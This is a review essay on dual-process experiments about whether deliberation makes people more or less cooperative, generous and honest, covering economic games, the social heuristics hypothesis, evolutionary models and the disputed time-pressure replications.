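# Does deliberation make people more or less ethical? Dual-process experiments and the comparison with reasoning language models

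## The question, the games and the two kinds of thinking

Since about 2000, psychologists and economists have run many experiments on whether people treat others better or worse when they think before they act. This work draws on two old views of human nature. One is that people are selfish by impulse and reason restrains them, as when someone finds a wallet, is tempted to keep the cash, then thinks again and hands it in. The other is that people are kind by impulse and calculation makes them less so, as when someone reaches for a coin to give to a beggar, reflects that nobody is watching, and walks on. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) describes current researchers who hold that generous choices require deliberate control over selfish impulses, and others who hold that the generous choice comes to mind first and that people consider their own gain only after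 deliberating. The second group's best-known theory is the social heuristics hypothesis, the claim that people intuitively do what usually benefits them in daily social life and that deliberation adjusts this to the particular situation.

Experiments can test whether deliberation changes how much people cooperate, share and tell the truth, and in which direction, but they cannot settle which picture of human nature is right in general. Experimenters randomly assign some people to decide quickly, or while holding a string of digits in memory, let others take their time, and compare what the groups do with real money. The effect could differ between behaviors, so Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, separately reviewed the evidence on cooperation, altruism, honesty and reciprocity (paying to reward or punish someone for an action).

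The dispute is also limited to anonymous encounters between people who meet only once, where kindness brings nothing in return. De Neys points out that even researchers who think generosity takes self-control accept that a parent shares with a child without having to reflect. More recently, researchers have put similar questions to language models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, although critics doubt that terms coined for human thinking fit a machine.

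### Intuition and deliberation

Dual-process theories explain judgments and choices by the interplay of intuition and deliberation. Intuition is fast and needs little working memory, the limited store in which people keep information while they use it. Deliberation is slower, takes effort and uses working memory. Psychologists also call intuition and deliberation Type 1 and Type 2 processing, or System 1 and System 2, and they often call deliberation "reflection".

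De Neys illustrates the distinction with two trays of marbles. Drawing a red marble wins a prize. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. The small tray gives a 10 percent chance of winning and the large tray 9 percent, yet people often choose the large one because it has more red marbles. On the usual dual-process account, this choice comes from intuition, and only people who go on to deliberate work out the ratio.

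Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, separate the features that define each kind of thinking from those that tend to accompany it. Deliberation draws heavily on working memory and involves cognitive decoupling, which means holding an imagined situation apart from the real one, as a person must do to ask what would happen if she kept the money. Intuition is autonomous, meaning it runs whenever its trigger appears and needs no controlled attention. Differences in speed, conscious awareness and correctness are typical but do not define either kind. Someone can apply a rule quickly and carelessly and still be deliberating, and Evans and Stanovich consider it a fallacy to infer intuition from speed alone.

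De Neys draws the line elsewhere, taking it as undisputed that deliberation is by definition the kind of thinking that demands more time and effort. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, repeat the objection that speed and effort do not reliably occur together and reveal little about the underlying process. The choice of definition affects how to read almost every experiment in the field, because an experimenter cannot switch deliberation on or off directly and has to act on something that goes with it. A ten-second limit acts on speed, which Evans and Stanovich treat as only a correlate of deliberation, while a list of digits to remember acts on working memory, which is closer to their definition. For Capraro, a time limit only has to make intuitive responses more frequent across a group, and it need not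 make any particular choice intuitive.

Theorists also differ on how intuition and deliberation combine. Evans and Stanovich think that intuition supplies a default response, which deliberation may or may not override. Others think that the two run at the same time and compete. De Neys objects to an assumption he finds throughout the field, which he calls exclusivity. It holds that intuition produces one response and only deliberation can produce the competing one. The stories of the wallet and the beggar both depend on this assumption, and he argues that the evidence does not solidly support it for either generosity or logic. If he is right, intuition can produce either the generous or the selfish choice, and a comparison of group averages shows only whether deliberation makes people more or less generous on average.

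Intuition and deliberation may not be two distinct processes. Forst and Glöckner had 128 people each make 60 choices between pairs of stocks, using four experts' forecasts. They told one group to decide spontaneously and as fast as possible, and the other to reflect and take its time. The reflective group chose better by a statistical standard. But the same computational model best described most people in both groups, and there was no sign that reflection led people to use step-by-step rules. The choices didn't affect anyone else's money, so the result doesn't directly bear on generosity. Researchers can study how deliberation affects ethical behavior without settling whether there are two processes, because they can compare more deliberation with less either way.

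These definitions don't make deliberation a better guide than intuition. Evans and Stanovich say that perhaps the most persistent fallacy about such theories is that intuition causes all bad thinking and deliberation necessarily leads to correct answers. *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* lists four functions of deliberation: controlling a response, generating one, justifying one, and regulation. Someone who stops to think about a profitable lie may therefore be resisting the temptation to tell it or composing a justification for telling it.

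### Cooperation

Most of the evidence comes from economic games, which are short tasks with fixed rules and real but usually small payments. In a public goods game, each player keeps money or puts it in a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players, whether or not they contributed.

Take four players and a pot that the experimenter doubles. One unit in the pot becomes two, and each of the four players receives 0.5. The giver is down by half a unit, the other three have gained 1.5 between them, and the group holds 2 where it held 1. In general, with *n* players and a multiplier *m*, a player who starts with *e* and contributes *c* ends with

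*e* − *c* + (*m*/*n*) × (the sum of all contributions).

The game poses a dilemma when *m* is larger than 1 and smaller than *n*, because each contribution then raises the group's total earnings but lowers the giver's. *The Collective Benefits of Feeling Good and Letting Go* (2015) draws on seven studies that used the same rules as the example and gave each player $0.40. A player's earnings in that game are as follows.

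| The player's choice | The other three give everything | The other three give nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Give all $0.40 | $0.80 | $0.20 |
| Keep all $0.40 | $1.00 | $0.40 |

A player earns $0.20 more by keeping the money, whatever the others do, yet if all four give, each ends up with twice as much as if all four keep it. Players who understood the rules and cared only about their own earnings would contribute nothing. But *Aging and wisdom* (2015) cites a meta-analysis of 27 studies in which players contributed an average of 37.7 percent of what they had.

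The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player counterpart. In its classic form, each player either cooperates or defects. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *The Collective Benefits of Feeling Good and Letting Go* also includes two studies of a graded version, in which each player could transfer any part of $0.40 to the other and the experimenters doubled the transfer. Two players who transfer everything end up with $0.80 each, while two who transfer nothing keep their $0.40. If one player transfers everything and the other transfers nothing, the first ends up with nothing and the second with $1.20.

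A contribution is evidence of goodwill only if the player knows that it costs something, and researchers disagree sharply about how many players do. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (2022) reports that most participants showed confusion about the payoffs when they played with computerized groupmates or answered direct questions, and that most admitted to wanting as much money as possible for themselves. Wang and colleagues, who made players pass a quiz before playing, concluded that only 2.5 to 4 percent misunderstood the game. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (2024), Strømland, Koppel and colleagues replied that 74 percent of players in one of Wang's two experiments got a separate comprehension question wrong after passing the quiz. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public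 goods does not promote cooperation* (2024), only 2.8 percent of participants said they had not fully understood the task, a figure that excludes anyone who misunderstood it without realizing. Leaving out the 2.8 percent did not change the results.

Confusion about the rules is a particular problem for research on deliberation, because time to think might clear it up. A player who contributes less after reflecting may have become less generous, or may only have understood the game better.

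### Giving and bargaining

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other must take what is given. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests a division and a responder accepts or rejects it; if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. According to *Individualism, Collectivism, and Allocation Behavior* (2023), proposers typically offer about 40 percent in the ultimatum game, dictators give about 30 percent, and responders are likely to turn down unfair offers, especially those below 20 percent. A responder who cared only about money would instead accept any positive offer, and a proposer who foresaw this would offer the smallest amount possible.

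A fair offer in the ultimatum game can be self-interested. *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* (2015) points out that a proposer who expects responders to reject low offers benefits from making a high one. Economists designed the dictator game to remove this motive by giving the receiver no power to refuse. Giving money away in this game fits Capraro's definition of altruism, which is paying a cost to raise someone else's payoff. It is less clear that keeping the money is wrong, since the dictator received it from an experimenter a few minutes earlier, has promised nothing, and is paired with a stranger whose only claim to it is taking part in the same study.

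Rejecting an unfair offer is even harder to classify, because it may be an act of justice or of spite. In *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014) found in two large experiments that some people who rejected offers divided the money fairly when they were dictators themselves, while others were spiteful.

*Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* (2017) distinguishes two groups among people who reject unfair offers. Of 453 participants, 263 rejected at least one offer of 500 yen or less. As a whole, these rejecters did not differ significantly on a measure of prosocial behavior from people who accepted every unfair offer. But 144 of them also paid to punish in a third-party punishment game, where a bystander can spend money to penalize someone who treated another person unfairly, and these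 144 scored well above the mean for prosocial behavior. The other 119 rejected unfair offers made to themselves but would not pay to punish as bystanders, and the study classes them as spiteful.

Plain anger may also play a part. *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* (2012) contrasts negative emotions with more calculated concerns, such as upholding fairness and protecting a reputation. If responders reject fewer offers after a delay, they may have calmed down, given up on fairness or lost interest in hurting the proposer, and we can't tell which from the rejection rate alone.

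### Honesty

The die-roll task measures cheating across a group. Each person rolls a die in private and reports the number, and the experimenter pays accordingly, for instance $1 for a one and $6 for a six. Honest reports from a large group average close to 3.5. If a hundred people report an average of 4.5, some of them have almost certainly lied, but the experimenter cannot tell who, because any reported six could be real. Comparisons therefore need large groups, and luck obscures any link between cheating and individual traits. Cheaters also take money from a research budget rather than a person, and some of them might never cheat a neighbor.

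In the deception game, one participant sends another a true or false message, and lying changes what each earns. Suppose that a true message pays both players $5, while a false one pays the sender $6 and the receiver $4. The lie then takes $1 from the receiver for the sender's benefit. But the experimenter can also set the payments so that a false message pays both players $6, or pays the receiver more at the sender's expense. Capraro therefore defines honesty tasks to include lies with good or bad consequences for either person. A lie that helps the receiver is both dishonest and kind, but a count of truthful messages records only the dishonesty. The count can also mislead in versions where the receiver reads the message and then chooses between options, because a sender who expects not to be believed can deceive by telling the truth.

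### Conduct and moral judgment

What people do in these games is distinct from what they say about moral dilemmas, which have their own large dual-process literature. In a typical dilemma, participants judge whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five. In the influential account that De Neys summarizes, intuition leads people to refuse to do harm, and deliberation leads them to conclude that five lives outweigh one. Participants usually give an opinion about an imaginary case, and no one gains or loses by it. Philosophers also disagree about which verdict is correct, so a shift toward saving the five can't be counted as more ethical without further argument. It also doesn't show whether the same person, given the same time to think, would share money with a stranger or report a die roll truthfully.

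## The theory that cooperation is a learned habit

In *Social heuristics shape intuitive cooperation* (2014), the psychologist David Rand and colleagues offered an explanation for any giving in anonymous one-shot games that is not due to confusion. Rand, Greene and Nowak had earlier reported in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012) that people who decided faster cooperated more.

According to the social heuristics hypothesis, people learn to cooperate out of habit because cooperation usually benefits them in daily life, where they mostly deal with others whom they will meet again or who will hear how they behaved. A worker who covers for a sick colleague, for example, can expect the favor back, while one who refuses gets a reputation for being unhelpful. People bring this habit to the laboratory and respond to a public goods game much as they would to a colleague's request. A player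 who stops to think, however, notices that the others are strangers who will never learn her name, and that she would earn more by keeping her money. Deliberation should therefore lower cooperation in such a game.

Under this hypothesis, someone whose daily dealings reward selfishness should also learn a selfish habit, so it does not imply that people are kind by nature. Capraro extends the idea to any one-shot game, proposing that people who rely on intuition behave as they would in a similar everyday situation, while people who deliberate treat the game as one-shot.

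Rand and his co-authors distinguish pure cooperation from strategic cooperation. In pure cooperation, a person gives up something that she will not get back. Strategic cooperation can serve her own long-run interest, because others may return the favor, think better of her or punish her if she refuses. Contributing $0.40 is pure cooperation in an anonymous game played once, but it may be strategic in a game with many rounds. Deliberation should lower only pure cooperation, because it moves people toward the choice that benefits them, and when that choice is to cooperate, habit and calculation lead to the same decision. *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality* takes its title from the prediction that deliberation does not reduce strategic cooperation.

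### Bear and Rand's model

A person who cooperates without thinking will sometimes lose out to people who think, so it isn't obvious that the habit could last. Adam Bear and Rand modeled this problem mathematically in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation* (2016). Agents meet in pairs, and strategies that earn more become more common over time. A share *p* of the encounters is repeated and the rest are one-shot. In a one-shot encounter, an agent that cooperates gives up *c* so that its partner gains a larger amount, *b*. The model treats a repeated relationship as a single payoff. Two cooperators earn *b* − *c* each, and otherwise both earn nothing, because an exploited partner soon stops cooperating. If *b* is 4 and *c* is 1, an agent earns the following:

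| Encounter and choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot, cooperate | 3 | −1 |
| One-shot, defect | 4 | 0 |
| Repeated, cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Repeated, defect | 0 | 0 |

An agent that relies on intuition makes the same choice in both kinds of encounter. If it deliberates, it learns which kind of encounter it is in and can choose accordingly, but deliberation takes time and attention the agent could have spent on something else. The amount required varies at random between encounters, with every value from zero to some maximum equally likely. A strategy consists of an intuitive choice, a choice for each kind of encounter after deliberation, and the most time and attention the agent will spend on deliberating.

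Consider an agent that cooperates by intuition. With probability *p* the encounter is repeated, and deliberation only confirms the choice that the agent would have made anyway, so it gains nothing. With probability 1 − *p* the encounter is one-shot, and deliberation lets the agent defect and save *c*, whatever its partner does. The expected gain from deliberating is

*p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × *c* = *c*(1 − *p*),

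and the agent does best to deliberate only when the cost is below that amount. Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017), in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*, restate the 2016 model and reach the same threshold by the same reasoning. With *c* = 1 and *p* = 0.6, the threshold is 0.4. If costs range from 0 to 1, the agent deliberates in 40 percent of encounters. It cooperates in every repeated encounter and, because it often doesn't stop to check, in 60 percent of the one-shot ones. If *p* rises to 0.8, the threshold falls to 0.2 and the agent cooperates in 80 percent of one-shot encounters. So the more often cooperation pays in ordinary life, the more of it spills over into situations where it does not.

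Cooperating also has to be a better habit than defecting. Suppose that partners cooperate in repeated encounters. Compared with an agent that defects, one that cooperates without deliberating then gains *b* − *c* with probability *p* and loses *c* with probability 1 − *p*. Cooperating is the better habit when *p*(*b* − *c*) > *c*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* > *c*/*b*. With the payoffs in the table, the habit can sustain itself when more than a quarter of encounters are repeated. Defecting without deliberating can sustain itself at any value of *p*, but Bear and colleagues find that selection begins to favor the cooperative strategy over it at about *p* = 0.3.

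Agents with a selfish habit never deliberate. Deliberating would let them recognize repeated encounters and cooperate in them, but cooperating there is beneficial only if the partner has deliberated too. Let *p* be 0.2 and let costs again range evenly from 0 to 1. If every partner deliberated, deliberating would be worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. If the others deliberate only when it costs less than 0.5, half of them do so in any encounter, and the value drops to 0.3. An agent should then deliberate only when the cost is no more than 0.3. Once everyone adopts that limit, the value drops to 0.18, and so on down to zero. In this model, selection therefore produces either agents that always defect without deliberating or agents that cooperate by habit and sometimes defect after deliberating, but never agents that deliberate to overcome a selfish impulse.

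Bear and Rand's agents inherit their strategies, whereas the social heuristics hypothesis concerns habits that people learn. *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning* (2023) comes closer to the hypothesis by simulating agents on a network who repeat whatever has earned them high payoffs. Like Bear and Rand's agents, they switch from a selfish habit to a cooperative one when repeated encounters become common enough.

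### What the result depends on

Jagau and van Veelen (2017) show in *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation in cooperation* that the slide toward zero deliberation depends on how the costs of deliberating are distributed. If *p* stays at 0.2 but deliberation nearly always costs close to 0.2, instead of anything from 0 to 1, then deliberating is worth more than it costs as soon as more than a third of partners deliberate, so it spreads instead of dying out. The population can then consist of what Jagau and van Veelen call dual-process defectors, who defect by intuition but cooperate after deliberating if the encounter is repeated. In an abstract in the Tinbergen Institute's *PhD Lunch Seminars Amsterdam* (2016), Jagau reports that distributions with a hump in the middle, such as the normal distribution, can have this effect. Such distributions are not unusual,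 and Bear and colleagues list the even spread of costs among their model's simplifications. Jagau and van Veelen also find populations in which agents wait to see whether a relationship will last instead of deliberating about it.

In a comment in the same issue of *Evolution*, Bear and Rand (2017) accepted that finding out what kind of encounter one is in can promote strategic cooperation as well as undermine altruistic cooperation. This concession matters less for laboratory experiments than it might seem, because a dual-process defector who deliberates in an anonymous one-shot game learns that defecting will have no repercussions, so it defects, as it would have done by intuition.

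Bear, Kagan and Rand had already relaxed another assumption, that agents never err when they deliberate and never notice anything when they act on intuition. If an agent misreads one encounter in ten when it deliberates, it risks defecting on a partner it will meet again. For *p* = 0.6 and the payoffs in the table, the threshold falls from 0.4 to about 0.18. If *b* then rises from 4 to 6, so that such a mistake hurts the agent more, the threshold falls to about 0.06. When cooperation does more good, agents deliberate less and therefore cooperate more in one-shot encounters, even though the extra benefit goes to someone else.

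When intuition can partly tell repeated encounters from one-time ones, selection may favor an agent that Bear and colleagues call a dual-process attender. It cooperates intuitively if the encounter looks repeated and deliberates to correct its errors. They suggest, for example, that people who use accent or skin color to guess who will return a favor might cooperate more with outsiders if they stopped to think. Anonymous computer games offer few such cues, so they expect players to show the plain habit of cooperating instead.

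| Strategy | Intuitive choice | Effect of deliberation in one-shot encounters | Effect of deliberation in repeated encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-process cooperator | Cooperate | Less cooperation | No change |
| Dual-process attender | Cooperate if the encounter seems repeated | Less cooperation | More cooperation |
| Dual-process defector | Defect | No change | More cooperation |

The table assumes that deliberation is accurate. Bear and colleagues claim that even error-prone deliberation never lowers cooperation in repeated encounters. But under their own rules, a cooperator who mistakes a repeated encounter for a one-shot one will defect, so a small drop is possible. Deliberation doesn't make any strategy in the table more cooperative in one-shot encounters.

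Myrseth and Wollbrant (2016), in *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation*, argue that Bear and Rand built this outcome into the model. An altruist still wants to cooperate after working out that they will get nothing in return. In the model, such an agent loses *c* in every one-shot encounter, earns less than agents that sometimes defect in such encounters, and dies out. The model therefore excludes people who remain generous after reflection, whom Myrseth and Wollbrant consider a large part of any human population. They point to strong reciprocity, the willingness to reward cooperators and punish cheats even at a personal loss, and to evidence that people feel satisfaction when they give to charity voluntarily. They conclude that the model is unsuitable for deciding whether human cooperation is intuitive.

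Bear and Rand replied that the model explains where altruism comes from. A person may help a stranger out of sympathy, with no thought of reward, and sympathy may have spread because helping usually benefited the helper. Many such emotions are intuitive, so the cooperative habit could take the form of emotions like sympathy. This seems a good answer for the person who helps on impulse, but it doesn't cover the person who thinks it over, sees that she will get nothing in return and gives anyway, because in the model accurate deliberation about a one-shot encounter always ends in defection. Only experiments can establish how many people are like her.

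### The self-control account

The rival self-control account holds that people care about fairness and want to return cooperation with cooperation, but the prospect of easy money arouses a selfish impulse that takes deliberate effort to resist. *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* calls this the deliberate-morality view and illustrates it with a dieter who picks an apple over a piece of cake. Deliberation lets the dieter act on a goal she already had.

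The account therefore works only if people already have cooperative goals. *Is intuition really cooperative?* describes strong reciprocity as an evolved preference for cooperation, in contrast to weak reciprocity, which serves self-interest. A person with strong reciprocity has a reason to cooperate in an anonymous one-shot game, and deliberation can help her act on it. Without that preference, she would not want to overcome any selfish impulse, so time to think should not make her generous. An older version of the view comes from Lawrence Kohlberg, a psychologist who tied moral conduct to moral reasoning. According to *Social setting, intuition, and experience in lab experiments interact to shape cooperative decision-making* (2015), his approach implies that promoting intuition should always undermine cooperation.

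*Rethinking spontaneous giving* tries to combine the two theories. In its experiments, people chose more selfishly under extreme time pressure, and also after a tiring task meant to use up their self-control. The paper speculates that players need a little thought to recognize that a strange game resembles ordinary life. On this account, they are selfish with almost no thought, fall back on their cooperative habit with slightly more, and with more still see that the habit does not pay. Cooperation would then rise and later fall as people think longer. However, an effect in either direction would fit this explanation unless researchers specify beforehand how much thought a given time limit allows.

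### Predictions on which the theories differ

The theories' predictions conflict most directly for anonymous one-shot games. The habit theory predicts that deliberation will lower cooperation, or have no effect on people who never acquired the habit, while the self-control theory predicts that deliberation will raise it. Finding no effect would count against a widespread cooperative habit, and would fit the self-control theory only if the players had no cooperative goals or felt no temptation.

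The two theories make more similar predictions when cooperation can benefit the cooperator. The social heuristics hypothesis predicts that deliberation should not reduce cooperation in repeated games, and may even increase it if some players are attenders or dual-process defectors. The self-control account also allows deliberation to increase cooperation in repeated games, because players have to resist an immediate gain for the sake of a longer relationship. Some apparently decisive results are therefore ambiguous. *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* found that people cooperated less when a second task occupied their working memory. This looks like a failure of self-control, but cooperation was also partly a way to avoid punishment by other players, and people may have needed working memory to see that.

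Only the social heuristics hypothesis gives a central role to a person's history. *Social setting, intuition, and experience in lab experiments interact to shape cooperative decision-making* found that cooperation did not differ between time pressure and time delay among residents of India who had never taken part in such games. Experienced participants cooperated more than inexperienced ones, but the difference was significant only under time pressure. This is weak support for the idea that experience shapes intuition, because experience with one-shot games could just as well have taught people that keeping the money pays. Montealegre and Jimenez-Leal (2019), in *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis*, tested a more definite prediction with 1,066 people in Colombia and the United Kingdom. If trusting people have learned that cooperation pays, trust should promote intuitive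 cooperation in particular. More trusting people cooperated more, but trust did not promote intuitive cooperation as predicted.

Evidence of cognitive conflict doesn't distinguish the theories either. Kieslich and Hilbig (2014) found that people who defected showed more conflict than people who cooperated, which could suggest that cooperation is the default and defectors have to override it. *Less cognitive conflict does not imply choice of the default option* objects that people might show just as much conflict when they try to resist an impulse and fail. Defectors could therefore have overridden a cooperative habit or failed to resist a selfish impulse.

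## Time-pressure experiments on cooperation and their replications

People who decide quickly in a public goods game may differ from slower people in many ways, so a link between speed and generosity does not show that thinking makes people less generous. Experimenters can test whether it does by controlling how long people take. *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012) reports ten studies, including two that controlled decision time, and other researchers soon disputed what those two showed.

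### The 2012 experiments

Both experiments used a four-player public goods game with a doubled pot. In Study 6, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, started with 40 cents each. In Study 7, 211 college students played in a laboratory and started with $4 each. After reading the rules, players chose their contribution with a slider on a new screen. Half of them, selected at random, had to decide within ten seconds, and the other half had to think for at least ten seconds.

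In both experiments, the time-pressure group contributed more than the time-delay group. In Study 7, it gave 58 percent of its money, compared with 42 percent for the time-delay group, a gap of 15.31 percentage points before rounding. This looked like direct support for the social heuristics hypothesis because people had been randomly assigned to the two groups. However, the comparison excluded everyone who broke the time rule, including 48 percent of the time-pressure group in Study 6.

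### How leaving people out can create an effect

Tinghög, Andersson, Bonn and colleagues (2013), in *Intuition and cooperation reconsidered*, objected to these exclusions. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, but excluding participants who didn't comply with their instructions may undo this, because it removes people who answered slowly from one group and people who answered quickly from the other.

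Suppose each group has 100 people. Half are quick deciders who give 60 percent of their money, and half are slow deciders who give 40 percent. Suppose also that the instructions don't affect what anyone gives. The slow deciders under time pressure miss the deadline, while everyone in the other group manages to wait.

| Group | Quick deciders give | Slow deciders give | Average of everyone | Average of those who complied |
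|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 60% | 40% (all late) | 50% | 60% |
| Time delay | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

Excluding participants who missed the deadline creates a gap of ten percentage points through selection bias, even though time pressure had no effect. The assumption that slow deciders give less is realistic, since Rand and his co-authors had found that faster people cooperated more.

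When many people answer late, excluding them can create a false effect. An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this bias by comparing everyone as randomly assigned, whether or not they complied, but it dilutes a real effect and may miss it. For example, if time pressure raised contributions by 12 points, but only among the third of people who answered in time, the gap between the full groups would be four points.

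The gap was no longer statistically significant in either 2012 experiment when all participants were included. Rand, Greene and Nowak replied that it was significant when they combined the two experiments. Tinghög's group also ran three replications with a simpler choice between cooperating and not cooperating, and found no effect of time pressure in any of them.

### The question of experience

*Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* (Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester, 2014) reported five more experiments on Mechanical Turk. In the first, some players had human groupmates and others had computers that contributed random amounts. The social heuristics hypothesis predicted that time pressure would have an effect only in the human groups, because a habit learned from dealing with people should not apply to random computers. Some players also learned beforehand what their groupmates had contributed. Time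 pressure had no significant effect in any version, and only three people missed the deadline, so late answers don't explain the result. But the version closest to the original compared just 33 people with 35. The hurried group gave an average of 20.8 of their 40 cents and the other group 17.1, a gap of about nine percentage points in the direction that Rand had found, which could easily be due to chance with so few players.

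In the next three experiments, Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester restored the original procedure's instructions, then its slider, and then its rule that players in the delay group keep track of the time themselves. They still found no significant difference.

Rand and his colleagues offered a possible explanation, that Mechanical Turk workers had become used to these games. In an April 2013 survey, the median American worker reported having played ten public goods games. Players who have learned that cooperating does not pay in them may no longer rely on their everyday habit. Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester therefore repeated the experiment with workers who said they had never played. After exclusions, 74 people remained, and the hurried group gave slightly less than the other group (19.4 cents against 21.7).

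This result is too imprecise to refute the explanation, because given the number of players and how much their contributions varied, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester's theoretical objection is stronger. Anyone who had played even once counted as experienced, and a single laboratory game seems unlikely to undo a habit built up over years of daily life.

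Cone and Rand (2014), in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, tested the role of experience in another way. If familiarity with the game suppresses the habit of cooperating, making the game look unfamiliar should bring it back. All 751 Mechanical Turk workers faced the same payoffs, but some read the usual text about a group and its "common project", while others read that they would compete against three opponents. In the competitive version, people contributed significantly more under time pressure than after a delay, but in the usual version the difference was not significant.

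Cone and Rand kept everyone in the analysis, including the 36 percent of hurried players who answered late and the 17 percent of the others who answered too soon, so selection bias cannot explain the result. The result also counts against the idea that hurried people do what the instructions seem to call for, since that should have made them more selfish in a competition. It repeated a pattern from an earlier experiment with 899 people, but both experiments came from Rand's group. Cone and Rand also inferred the role of familiarity from the wording of the game and did not compare new players with practiced ones.

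### The replication in 21 laboratories

By then the published results conflicted, and most of the experiments were too small to settle the matter. *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) describes a much larger test of Study 7. For this kind of report, laboratories commit in advance to a shared procedure and analysis, and the journal publishes all the completed results, whatever the outcome. Rand provided the original materials and advised on the procedure. Twenty-one laboratories in 12 countries tested 3,596 people aged 18 to 34, nearly all of them students, who could contribute up to $4 or a comparable local sum. At Rand's suggestion, the laboratories added a timer to the decision screen that counted down from ten seconds for the time-pressure group and up from zero for the time-delay group.

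In the replication by Bouwmeester and colleagues, 65.9 percent of the people under time pressure answered too late, while only 7.5 percent of those told to wait answered too soon. The main intention-to-treat analysis, chosen beforehand, included these people and showed almost no difference in cooperation between the groups. When the researchers kept only those who complied, as the original study had done, they found a large difference.

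| Who is included | Original Study 7 | 21 laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.6 points (−1.84 to 19.00) | −0.37 points (−2.60 to 1.86) |
| Only those who complied | 15.31 points | 10.37 points |

Each figure is the contribution under time pressure minus the contribution after a delay. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, which give plausible values for the true difference. The original study's interval is wide and includes zero, while the replication's is narrow and centered close to zero.

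In individual laboratories, the gap between the full groups ranged from −9.36 to 7.87 points, which is no more variation than chance would produce. Average generosity varied far more across laboratories. Students under time pressure gave 44 percent of their money in the Spanish laboratory and 86 percent in the Hungarian one. The results also did not support the idea that experience with similar studies had hidden the effect. When Bouwmeester and colleagues excluded everyone with such experience, the difference among the remaining 2,000 people was −2.19 points.

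The Danish laboratory's result depends heavily on whether students who broke the time rule are included. With everyone included, the 107 hurried students gave 53.5 percent on average, and the 109 delayed students gave 61.0 percent. Without those who broke the rule, the delayed students' average was 60.0 percent, but the 42 remaining hurried students averaged 73.3 percent. The 65 hurried students who missed the deadline must therefore have given about 41 percent on average. Either they were less generous to begin with, or something about being hurried and missing the deadline made them less generous.

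Bouwmeester and colleagues favored the first explanation. The full groups did not differ, so time pressure could have made the students who answered in time more cooperative only if it made those who answered late less cooperative. Under the social heuristics hypothesis, this would mean that the late students deliberated even more than the people told to wait and think. Bouwmeester and colleagues saw no evidence for this and concluded that the experiment did not show an effect of time pressure on cooperation.

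### Rand's response

In *Reflections on the Time-Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report*, Rand (2017) pointed out that the laboratories had reproduced his result as originally published. The gaps of 15.31 and 10.37 points among people who complied did not differ significantly. He called the new results ambiguous on whether time pressure had caused the gap. He also reported that his two 2012 experiments, when combined and with all participants included, gave an effect of 6.0 points (interval 1.1 to 10.9).

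One of his arguments was that including people who missed the deadline dilutes the effect. If time pressure works only on people who answer in time, and only 34.1 percent did, the difference between the full groups is about a third of the true effect. Dividing the upper end of the interval by that share shows that the true effect could be as large as 5.45 points (1.86 / 0.341). But the same calculation for the lower end gives −7.6 points, so the data are also compatible with time pressure making people more selfish. Even 5.45 points is only about half of the 10.37-point gap among people who complied, so dilution alone is unlikely to explain why the two analyses disagree.

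Rand also suspected that the timers, which he had proposed in the hope that more people would answer in time, had affected the results. Players who watched the clock reach zero could still enter or change a contribution. They may have assumed that their choice no longer counted and picked an amount at random, become confused and started to deliberate, or felt annoyed with the experimenter. Any of these reactions could have lowered their contributions and concealed a rise among the players who answered in time. This would account for the Danish figures, but only if the two effects cancelled almost exactly on average across 21 laboratories. Rand acknowledged that he had thought of this explanation only after seeing the results. The data could not settle the question, because for many participants the software had not recorded whether they changed their choice after time ran out.

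Rand then looked for direct signs of selection bias. The laboratories had asked participants about their trust in others, experience with such games, understanding of the rules and several other characteristics. If one of these characteristics explained why people who answered in time were more generous, adjusting for it should have shrunk the gap, but the gap grew slightly, from 10.3 to 11.8 points. People who complied were somewhat more likely to be men, but men gave less than women, so this could not have inflated the gap. Rand acknowledged that the analysis cannot rule out differences that nobody measured. A plausible one is how strongly a person already leans toward giving or keeping, since someone without doubts can answer quickly.

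Rand's last test compared laboratories. If time pressure has a real effect that latecomers dilute, dropping them should widen the gap between the groups most in the laboratories where it was largest with everyone included. The correlation between the original gap and its growth was 0.36, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When Rand deliberately created selection bias, by dropping selfish people from the time-pressure group and generous people from the other, the correlation was −0.56. The contrast makes it unlikely that lateness is simply a sign of selfishness, though a weaker link between them could still produce part of the gap.

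Rand still believed that deliberation undermines cooperation in anonymous one-shot games, but he now relied mostly on experiments that encouraged intuition by means other than time limits. He accepted that time pressure, at least in this form, was a poor way to study the question. Bouwmeester and colleagues likewise suggested that researchers either find a procedure that people can follow or use a different method.

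### Confusion about the game

Even if everyone had answered on time, many players' contributions would be poor evidence of generosity because those players misunderstood the payoffs. After making their decisions, players in these experiments were asked which contribution would earn the most for the group and which would earn the most for themselves. In Study 6, 45.6 percent got at least one answer wrong, as did 35.9 percent in the 21 laboratories.

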